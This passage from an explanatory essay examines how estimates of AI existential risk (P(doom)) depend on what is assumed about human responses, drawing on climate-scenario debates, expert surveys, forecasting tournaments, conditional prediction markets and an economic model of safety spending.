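Equal weights depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, so they aren't neutral. Someone who lists two possibilities for AI, "governments do nothing" and "governments respond", gives each 50%. If they split the second into a national law and an international treaty, the probability that governments do nothing falls to a third, even though they have learned nothing new about governments.

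#### Asking experts to compare scenarios

Experts consider some levels of future emissions more likely than others. For *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Ho, Budescu and colleagues recruited 44 specialists at a workshop in Venice, most of whom developed or used emission scenarios. The researchers divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and showed each specialist all 15 pairs of ranges. For each pair, the specialist moved a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers calculated each specialist's probabilities from these comparisons and let the specialist adjust them.

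This method avoids a common problem with direct questions. When people estimate how likely several outcomes are, one at a time, they tend to think of reasons why each might happen, and their answers often add up to more than 100%. An earlier study found extreme cases of this among delegates at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Anyone who separately estimates the chances of a treaty, a race and a voluntary slowdown in AI could make the same mistake, which would make their overall P(doom) too high.

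Ho and colleagues dropped six people whose comparisons contradicted one another too badly, leaving 38. The typical specialist's middle estimate was about 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but individuals differed widely. The study shows that experts can express a consistent opinion on the subject, but nobody will know whether the opinions are accurate until 2100. The researchers acknowledged that groupthink might have affected the answers.

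The specialists in the study had to assume that climate policy would be "mild, at best" and estimate emissions on that basis. They were also not asked how likely weak policy was, which is the probability Grübler and Nakićenović would have found hardest to accept. Wigley and Raper had likewise averaged over baseline scenarios, which leave out new climate policies. Their range of warming was an average over population, technology and economic growth, but it was still conditional on inaction on climate policy.

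#### How well the objection applies to AI

Leaving out the probabilities of human choices is easier to justify for climate change than for AI, because physics determines much of how emissions affect warming. According to Ord's 2024 talk, the IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide is now 2.5 to 4°C, after 40 years at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Climate scientists can therefore give a fairly firm estimate for each emissions path without estimating how likely each path is.

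Nobody has a comparable range for what a superintelligent AI would do under a given policy. Researchers disagree about P(D | a) at least as much as about P(a), because they have no past cases and no agreed model for either. Someone who rejects overall estimates of P(doom) because they include guesses about governments should be almost as suspicious of inaction estimates, which depend on guesses about machines that don't exist yet. Even climate science needs personal judgement. In 2001, the IPCC said that its confidence in many important outcomes took the form of subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief.

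One compromise is to publish the conditional probabilities and leave the weights to the reader. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) described climate studies that do this by examining the conditions under which the world is more or less likely to meet a given temperature target. For AI, this would mean stating the risk under a race, a treaty and so on without saying how likely each is. The reader then learns how risky the speaker thinks each choice is, but may mistake one of the conditional figures for a forecast. Climate scientists spent years arguing over one case in which many readers made this mistake.

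### When readers take a scenario for a forecast

Four later scenarios, called Representative Concentration Pathways or RCPs, covered a wide range of possible emissions. Higher numbers in their names mean a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, assumes a world of 12 billion people that increasingly uses coal, and the lowest, RCP2.6, assumes that every country takes part in climate policy. Like the scenarios of 2000, they came without probabilities. The IPCC had defined a scenario as an image of the future "without ascribed likelihoods", not a prediction or forecast.

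Many people used RCP8.5 as a forecast anyway. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies had focused on it, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". That name suggests the world will probably follow RCP8.5 without a concerted effort to cut emissions. In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters, in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and to use more realistic baselines.

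A reader might think that RCP8.5 is what happens without new climate policy, when emissions could be lower even then, for example because renewable energy is cheap. A reader might also treat the no-new-policy baseline as a prediction, forgetting that governments may adopt new policies. Someone who makes both mistakes overestimates future warming for two reasons. People can make the same mistakes with P(doom) figures. A speaker can imagine a more reckless kind of inaction than is likely, and a listener can then mistake the resulting figure for an overall estimate.

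Some researchers defended RCP8.5 as a baseline. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), a paper by Christopher Schwalm and colleagues, compared total human carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 with the total in each pathway. RCP8.5 was within 1% of the historical figure and remained the closest match up to 2050. According to TABLE's summary, the researchers checked two baselines: "business as usual", which included only policies already in force, and "business as intended", which added those that governments had announced but not yet carried out. Critics replied that two newer scenarios with more moderate emissions matched the near-term totals much better.

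The paper makes a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades. It gives weaker support for using the scenario to describe 2100, because two paths can have similar totals for years before they separate. By 2024, Ord considered it clear that the world was not on RCP8.5 and was heading somewhere between the two lowest pathways. He partly credited efforts to cut emissions, so the change doesn't by itself prove that RCP8.5 was a bad guess about a world without those efforts.

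The climate scientist Michael Mann worried about how people would use a lower estimate of business-as-usual warming. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) complained that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather, which put that warming at about 3°C instead of the usual 3 to 5°C. His complaint was partly about politics, and a baseline can be accurate even when people draw bad conclusions from it. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to stop using the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think dropping it would settle much.

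The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) explained that the IPCC's next assessment would replace the RCPs with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe five ways that societies could develop. Climate scientists present these, like the RCPs, as possible futures, without saying how likely each one is.

Someone who won't assign exact probabilities to human choices can still put bounds on the overall P(doom), because it is an average of the estimates for each choice and must lie between the lowest and the highest. If the risk is 60% given inaction and 10% given a response, the overall estimate must be between 10% and 60%. If they think a response is more likely than not, the upper limit falls to 35%, and if they think it is at least 80% likely, the limit falls to 20%. Giving a range like this separates the speaker's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about people, and doesn't require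 them to be more precise about governments than they can be.

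## What surveys and forecasting panels ask

Someone who gives a P(doom) in an interview can choose what to condition it on. For example, Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. But survey respondents have to answer the question as written. If it doesn't specify what governments and companies will do, each respondent has to decide what to assume, and the published median may mix estimates that assume inaction with estimates over all future actions.

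### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey contained three versions of a question about extinction, and each respondent received one at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

- The general version asks how likely "future AI advances" are to make humanity extinct or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness.
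- The control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The century version is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

No version of the question mentions a response by governments, companies or researchers. None tells respondents to assume that anyone will build human-level AI, so they also have to allow for the chance that nobody does. The 1,321 people who answered the general version in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

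AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general version had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces the quartiles, which show that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. These opinions are almost two years old, and the organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, were probably underrepresented.

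The doubling could mean that researchers came to see AI as more dangerous or that they lost confidence in governments. We can't tell which, because the question doesn't specify the technology or the response to it. The change may also be smaller than it looks, since people tend to answer in round numbers and the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Read literally, the general version is a question about the overall probability, which includes the effect of people's efforts to prevent the outcome. One of Hanania's readers made this point about the low answers, saying that some surely allow for governments banning or seriously restricting the technology. Another warned against arguing that regulation is unnecessary because experts aren't worried, since the experts may be unworried because they expect regulation.

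But a respondent in a hurry could easily overlook all of this and picture the technology alone, because the wording describes advances in AI as the cause of the catastrophe and doesn't mention people. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. An overall estimate has to include the chance that they get it, and a respondent who pictured only the technology would leave that chance out.

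Small changes in wording affected the answers. IFLScience reported that in 2023 the share of respondents who gave more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the question. Because respondents were randomly assigned a question, differences of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain the range. The results don't show how assuming inaction would change the answers, because none of the three versions included that condition.

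### A cause is not a condition

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered, according to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, which he published earlier, gives the wording. Both questions asked how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of a specified cause. One gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

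"As a result of humanity not doing enough" and "if humanity does not do enough" refer to different probabilities, though they are easy to confuse. The commuter from the first section had a 50% chance of missing her train if she set no alarm, and a 14% chance overall. In 100 mornings, she set no alarm on 20 and missed 10 trains on those days. She also missed 5% of her trains when the alarm rang, so she would probably have missed one of those 10 anyway. The probability that she misses the train as a result of setting no alarm is therefore about 9%.

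A condition such as inaction limits which futures are considered, and the probability of catastrophe in those futures can be as high as 100%. A question about catastrophes due to a particular cause counts only some of them, so the answer can't be higher than the overall estimate for the same outcome. In the usual case, where effort reduces risk, the inaction estimate is above the overall estimate and the answer to Bensinger's question is below it.

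To answer the question properly, a respondent has to predict how much safety research people will do, how likely catastrophe is after that much research, and how many of those catastrophes more research would have prevented. Very different beliefs can lead to the same low answer. Someone who thinks AI is safe would answer close to zero, and so would someone who thinks AI would be deadly without safety research but expects plenty of it. Even someone certain of doom should answer close to zero if they believe no amount of research could make superintelligence safe, because a lack of research would not be the cause.

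Some individual answers show respondents struggling with this. One person gave 68% for too little research and 63% for AI systems not doing what people intended, and said it was unclear whether the first figure should include cases where some people do enough research and others ignore it. Another gave 30% and 50%. Two more gave the same number for both, one answering 10% and the other 60%. Bensinger advised caution because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and because averages leave out the caveats that many attached.

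Another survey from the same period asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI without specifying how AI would cause it. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Someone who helped run it noted that leaving out the cause should have made its results higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. The two surveys reached different people and defined the outcome differently. Bensinger's outcome, a future worth "drastically less than it could have been", might include one in which humanity survives comfortably but wastes most of its potential. The same person also said that Bensinger's survey "conditioned" on its causes, so even people who design these surveys use the same word for specifying a cause and for assuming a condition.

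### What forecasters include

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance of human extinction and of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes by 2100. The experts' medians were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median superforecaster gave about 2%. These questions stated no condition on how people respond, so the natural answer is an overall estimate, and experienced forecasters are used to taking everyone's likely behaviour into account.

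The tournament's 169 participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that their views hardly converged and that they disagreed most about AI. Karger and colleagues left the reason for the disagreement open. Part of the gap could be explained if the AI experts assumed no response to the technology while the superforecasters allowed for one, though the participants exchanged millions of words of argument and had every opportunity to notice such a difference.

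The Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey it conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, does state a condition, but one about the technology. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The catastrophe is again the death of more than 10% of people within five years, this time caused by AI. The median expert's estimates were:

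| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both columns still average over what people might do about the danger. In their written explanations, some forecasters said they expected warning events to bring in protective rules before any catastrophe killed that many people. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So the 10% for rapid progress is not their estimate of the risk if nobody reacted. To get that estimate, the Institute would have to ask about rapid progress with no new restrictions. Also asking about rapid progress under strict rules would show how much the experts expect the rules to help.

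### The epidemic study

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to this in a 2025 study of a smaller danger, that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, might help someone make a biological weapon. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary memo of the same title specifies that the forecasts were for 2028.

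The median expert put the risk at 0.3% with no condition attached, and at 1.5% if LLMs had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

The Forecasting Research Institute then added two safeguards to the scenario. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their strongest models (the numbers that make a trained model work) private and protect the models against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Major economies would require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In both, the two safeguards together brought the estimated risk back to near the baseline.

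These experts thought stronger models would multiply the risk by five and good safeguards would remove nearly all of the increase. Someone who heard only the baseline, or only the risk with safeguards, could conclude that the experts saw little danger in AI.

Even the 1.5% is not quite an estimate of the risk given inaction. Its condition specifies what the models can do but not which safeguards are in place, so an expert who expected governments to require screening anyway could already have allowed for that in their estimate. A question that ruled out new safeguards might have produced a higher number.

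The baseline also depended on the experts' guesses about how soon such models would arrive. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, adds that newer research with SecureBio suggested that LLMs had already reached some of the hypothetical abilities. Unless they also expected the safeguards, an expert who learned this would have to raise their 0.3% baseline towards their own 1.5%, even though their view of how dangerous such models are had not changed.

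A later laboratory trial let the forecasters check their beliefs against evidence, but nobody can run a comparable trial of an AI takeover. The research group Active Site randomly assigned people access to LLMs and measured how well they performed laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters predicted the results better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, which came from mid-2025, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. After also seeing one another's forecasts, they agreed more closely. They thought the chance of an outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found that LLMs made people five times as successful.

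### Changing the condition and keeping the outcome

In March 2026, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares of MIRI added a condition to the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard University. They told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). This produces a kind of inaction estimate, but the condition rules out only outside interference, so the companies could still do their own safety work.

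Soares was there to talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range. The median AI researcher had said 5% in 2023. Kestin and Soares accept that their added sentence may have raised the answers, but they list several other differences from the 2023 survey. For example, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced since 2023. Giving half the audience the question without the extra sentence would have isolated its effect.

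One large study did vary the assumed response to AI risk while keeping the outcome the same. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk would do by late 2030 in two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with the risks.

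The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm fell for every one of the 24 risks. These five include the largest reductions:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

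For these risks, the probability under business as usual is about 1.6 to 2.4 times as high as with mitigations. Ord's business-as-usual figure was twice his overall one, but the similarity means little because pragmatic mitigations are a single course of action, whereas Ord was averaging over everything people might do. The experts did not estimate how likely each scenario was, which would have been a first step toward calculating their overall estimates.

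The outcome is also far milder than doom. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Experts who believe that ordinary precautions would prevent most disasters of this size may not expect those precautions to stop a superintelligence.

Saeri and colleagues kept both scenarios short because they worried that precise ones would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Experts would have had little reason to rate a risk higher in the scenario with extra precautions, so the size of the change is more informative than its direction.

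The University of Queensland (2026) stated the condition less exactly when it announced the results. Its press release describes the business-as-usual finding as what experts expect over five years "if no action is taken to reduce risk". In the study, existing precautions continue and only additional ones are missing. Readers of the press release might therefore think the experts rated a much more reckless world than they did.

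Even a group's typical answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critical forum post, mentions a 2023 survey by the Institute in which different wording changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the lower estimate must have been no more than about one in 750,000. Respondents whose answers move that far probably had no settled estimate before they read the question.

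Nobody appears to have published an experiment on estimates of existential catastrophe that changes only the condition. Researchers could more easily run one on AI systems than on people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 models given the AI Impacts question, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This could easily be repeated with and without a condition, but the results would show how models respond to the wording, and people may interpret it differently.

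A proper test would randomly divide AI researchers into three groups and ask all of them about the same outcome over the same period. One group would get the usual question with no condition. Another would be asked to assume that nobody adds to today's efforts on safety and regulation. The last would be asked to average over everything that governments, companies and researchers might do, including nothing. Each respondent would see only one question, which avoids the Delphi study's problem of inviting people to give a lower number for the safer scenario.

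AI Impacts' surveys already have enough participants for such an experiment. In 2024, 1,489 researchers answered one of the extinction questions, which is enough for three groups of about 500. If the standard deviation of their answers is around 25 percentage points, an experiment of that size would detect a five-point difference between two groups' averages nearly 90% of the time.

Afterwards, the experimenters could ask the group given no condition what response it had assumed. If that group's estimates resembled those of the group told to suppose inaction, the AI Impacts medians would be too high to use as forecasts for a world that is likely to respond well. If they resembled those of the group told to average over possible responses, anyone quoting the medians as the risk of doing nothing would understate how high the surveyed researchers think that risk is.

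## Which probability a decision needs

The commuter who sometimes forgets her alarm misses her train on 14% of mornings. When she is already in bed and wondering whether to get up and set it, she has to compare a 50% chance of missing the train without the alarm with a 5% chance with it. The 14% doesn't help her decide because it also reflects how often she remembers the alarm, which has no bearing on whether it is worth setting tonight.

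Economists and philosophers usually analyse such choices by expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that action and adds the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the expected utility of an action a is:

EU(a) = U(no catastrophe) − P(D | do(a)) × L − C(a)

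- P(D | do(a)) is the probability of catastrophe if someone brings action a about.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe, meaning how much worse it is than no catastrophe.
- C(a) is the cost of the action.

Subtracting the same expression for another action, b, gives the difference between them:

EU(a) − EU(b) = [P(D | do(b)) − P(D | do(a))] × L − [C(a) − C(b)]

Action a is better if the risk it removes, multiplied by the loss, is greater than its extra cost. The overall estimate, P(D), appears in neither formula.

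Suppose two officials both put P(D) at 20% and are considering a safety programme that costs 5% of L. One thinks the risk is 30% without the programme and 10% with it, and that the government has an even chance of adopting it. The other thinks the risk is 20% either way. By their own beliefs, the first official should support the programme, which is worth four times its cost, and the second should oppose it. A minister who asked them only for their P(doom) would not learn about this difference.

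A government deciding whether to fund safety research holds only its own choice fixed. Its estimate of the risk under each option still has to average over everything that companies, researchers and other governments might do. An estimate of the risk if the whole world does nothing would mislead it almost as badly as the overall estimate, because others will probably respond even if this government doesn't.

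### When the overall estimate is the right one

Some decisions depend on the risk without affecting it. A couple saving for retirement can't make AI safer by changing how much they save, so the risk is the same under every savings plan and equals their overall estimate. If they put the chance of a catastrophe before retirement at 10%, money saved for old age is worth about 90% of what it otherwise would be to them. If they used a 30% estimate that assumes nobody responds to the danger, they would save too little.

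Insurers are in a similar position, but they need estimates for disasters smaller than extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim after that. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. An insurer should use estimates like these to set premiums, because claims will depend on what happens after everyone has taken whatever precautions they take. But an insurer that makes customers adopt safeguards changes the risk, and to choose which ones to require, it needs to know the risk with and without them.

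Overall estimates also let people compare dangers. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

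Comparisons between risks are fair only if every estimate makes the same assumption about future action. Comparing the risk from AI given inaction with the risk from pandemics after all the vaccines and monitoring that people will pay for makes AI look relatively worse than it is. Even a fair comparison doesn't settle where to spend money, because removing a small risk cheaply may be a better use of a budget than working on a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

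### Learning of an action and bringing it about

Suppose the commuter mostly forgets her alarm on nights when she comes home exhausted, and sleeps through alarms when she is exhausted. Then tiredness caused some of the missed trains on mornings without an alarm, and setting it on those nights would not have cut her risk from 50% to 5%. A colleague who learns that she set no alarm can still use the 50% to predict whether she will be late, but she would be wrong to use it to work out how much the alarm would help.

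In statistics, P(D | a) is the probability of outcome D on learning that action a happened, and P(D | do(a)) is the probability of D if someone intervenes to make action a happen. The two differ whenever something influences both the action and the outcome. This is likely true of AI policy, because governments will probably do more if they see signs of danger.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that governments are more likely to agree on a treaty if it is hard:

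| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a treaty follows | 60% | 20% |
| Risk without a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Risk with a treaty | 30% | 5% |

The treaty halves the risk whether alignment is hard or easy. In 1,000 imagined futures with these proportions, alignment is hard in 500 and easy in 500. Governments sign a treaty in 300 of the hard futures and 100 of the easy ones. Catastrophe follows in 90 of those hard futures and 5 of those easy ones, which is 95 out of 400, or 23.8%. Without a treaty, catastrophe follows in 120 of the remaining 200 hard futures and 40 of the remaining 400 easy ones, which is 160 out of 600, or 26.7%. Catastrophe happens in 255 of the 1,000 futures, so the overall estimate is 25.5%.

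Someone who learns that governments have signed a treaty should lower their estimate of P(doom) by less than two percentage points. The treaty does a lot of good, but the news of it is also evidence that alignment is hard.

The treaty's effect is the difference in risk between having it in all 1,000 futures and having it in none, whether or not governments would have signed it anyway. If every future has the treaty, catastrophe happens in 150 hard futures and 25 easy ones, or 17.5% of the total. If none has it, catastrophe happens in 300 hard futures and 50 easy ones, or 35%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 17.5 percentage points, six times the difference between the two observed figures. If it cost 5% of the loss from a catastrophe, a government that relied on the observed figures would wrongly reject it.

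Both calculations use the same risks from the table but weight them differently:

P(D | treaty) = P(hard | treaty) × 30% + P(easy | treaty) × 5%

P(D | do(treaty)) = P(hard) × 30% + P(easy) × 5%

The chance that alignment is hard is 75% in the first line, because most treaties happen in hard futures. It is 50% in the second, because making governments sign does not make alignment harder. Anyone who can list the things that influence both the decision and the outcome can use this method. They estimate the risk for each way those things could turn out, then weight each estimate by how likely that was before anyone knew the decision.

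If the world responds more strongly to danger, the observed figures can make a helpful treaty look harmful. Suppose a treaty follows in 90% of hard futures and 10% of easy ones. The observed risk is then 27.5% with a treaty and 15% without. An observer who compared the two groups would think the treaty nearly doubled the risk, although it halves the risk in every future.

In the example, the question of how likely catastrophe is if governments do nothing also has two valid answers. A forecaster who imagines learning in 2040 that governments did nothing should say 26.7%, because their inaction suggests that nothing had alarmed them. A campaigner who wants to know what would happen if governments were prevented from acting should say 35%. An overall estimate has to be calculated from figures like the forecaster's, which treat governments' choices as evidence. Weighting figures like the campaigner's,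 17.5% with a treaty and 35% without, by the chance of each outcome gives 28%, which is too high.

#### Evidence about the climate

Ord drew the same distinction in his 2024 talk when he explained why the existential risk from climate change had fallen. People had cut emissions below business as usual, which made the world safer. Over the same period, scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming look less likely. Ord called this second change "not causal, but evidential", because the research showed that the danger was smaller than people had thought but did not reduce it.

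A government can take credit only for the first of these changes, but it needs to consider both when deciding what to do next. If the climate is less sensitive to carbon dioxide, cutting emissions by a tonne prevents less damage. Evidence about a danger matters to a decision because it changes the estimated risk under each action, sometimes by different amounts.

#### Forecasts after a warning

Asking experts how an event would change their P(doom) can easily give results that look causal. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts worried about AI how various events would change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which averaged 17%. One event was a warning in which AI systems deprive large numbers of people of basic rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping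 5% of its voters from voting in a national election. The five experts who answered this question put its chance at 37%. On average, they said it would multiply their extinction estimate by 1.9, which would raise 17% to about 32%.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* summary found this surprising. A warning probably means that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it could also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. The reader saw no obvious reason for the first effect to be larger. The experts' answers combine the two effects, so we can't tell from the 1.9 how much good or harm they expect the warning itself to do.

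The researchers replied that very few experts had answered each question, and that this kind of warning might not provoke a useful response or might be hard to recover from. In another study, they had asked about a series of worsening incidents that kill many people or do great damage. The worried participants, many of whom took part in both studies, said such incidents would lower their P(doom), mostly because they expected people to react. Whether a warning raises or lowers P(doom) therefore seems to depend on the kind of warning, though the samples are too small to settle this.

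McCaslin and colleagues also asked eight superforecasters about the loss of rights. Their average multiplier was 13, mostly because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven averaged about one.

Another answer shows even more clearly why such figures don't describe the effect of an action. The superforecasters said that learning there was no aligned AGI in 2070 would lower their estimate of extinction by about a fifth, presumably because there might well be no AGI at all in that case. Their answer doesn't imply that stopping alignment research would reduce the risk.

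### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a certain event happens. People read the price as the event's probability, so a contract that sells for 12 cents implies a 12% chance. In a conditional market, everyone gets their money back unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system he called futarchy, in which governments run one conditional market for each option and choose the option with the best forecast.

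The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional market prices don't reliably show what a policy would cause. One market could estimate the chance of an AI disaster if governments sign a treaty, and another could estimate it if they don't. Each price is conditional on observing what governments do, so the difference may partly reflect other circumstances that made them more or less likely to sign. Dynomight compares this to medical statistics. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death by a little at most.

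The same problem would affect a market on nuclear war that is conditional on the United States enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other and what the decision suggests about the president, who might be in a mood to do other dangerous things. An earlier post, Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), gives an example in which the market implies a one-in-three chance of a nuclear strike on the United States if Hillary Clinton becomes president. Her election doesn't cause the strike, but both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power in North Korea.

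Hanson acknowledged part of this problem in 2013. He wrote that if decision-makers know things that traders don't, a decision can reveal that hidden information, and prices then reflect what to expect given the information instead of the effect of the decision itself. Dynomight argues, using an example with two coins, that the prices would still be wrong if the market itself made the decision, even though no official would then have hidden information.

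Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and you think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other one. Coin A is the better choice, but you should pay more for a contract on coin B because you can lose little and gain a lot. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and you will get your money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, its price will rise and you will win.

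Hanson replied in the comments that prices converge on whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should want that estimate. Dynomight pointed out that this is different from claiming that prices converge on P(D | do(a)). Another commenter thought that the distortion affects only options that are unlikely to win. Once traders' bids are high enough to get an option chosen, they can't rely on a refund, so they have to bid what they think it is worth. On this view, the market can still pick the best option even if the prices of the others are wrong. That would be enough to choose between policies, but not to estimate how much a policy reduces the risk.

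Conditional markets can measure causal effects if the organisers make the decision at random in a small share of cases and settle the bets only in those cases. This won't work for a treaty on AI between the United States and China, because the two governments won't decide at random whether to sign. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like any other non-experimental statistics. A price is evidence about what an action would do, but people also have to consider what else could explain it.

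### Charles Jones's model of spending on AI risk

A decision about how much to spend on safety involves more than two actions, since there is a different risk at every level of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk as a function of effort. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and that it carries a single risk of killing everyone, which arrives about ten years from now. If society spends x on reducing it, the risk is:

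δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1% in his main example.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, which he sets at half.
- α is how effective the spending is. In the main example, a full year's GDP (everything a country produces in a year) would remove half of the removable risk.

Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Society should keep spending until the lives another dollar would be expected to save are worth no more than what people could otherwise buy with it.

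American government agencies value an average life at around $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head, about $85,000. Jones also points to the Covid pandemic, which killed roughly 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

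In the main example, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' worth of GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level rises to 23.2% of GDP if the starting risk is 2%, and falls to 8.3% if it is 0.5%.

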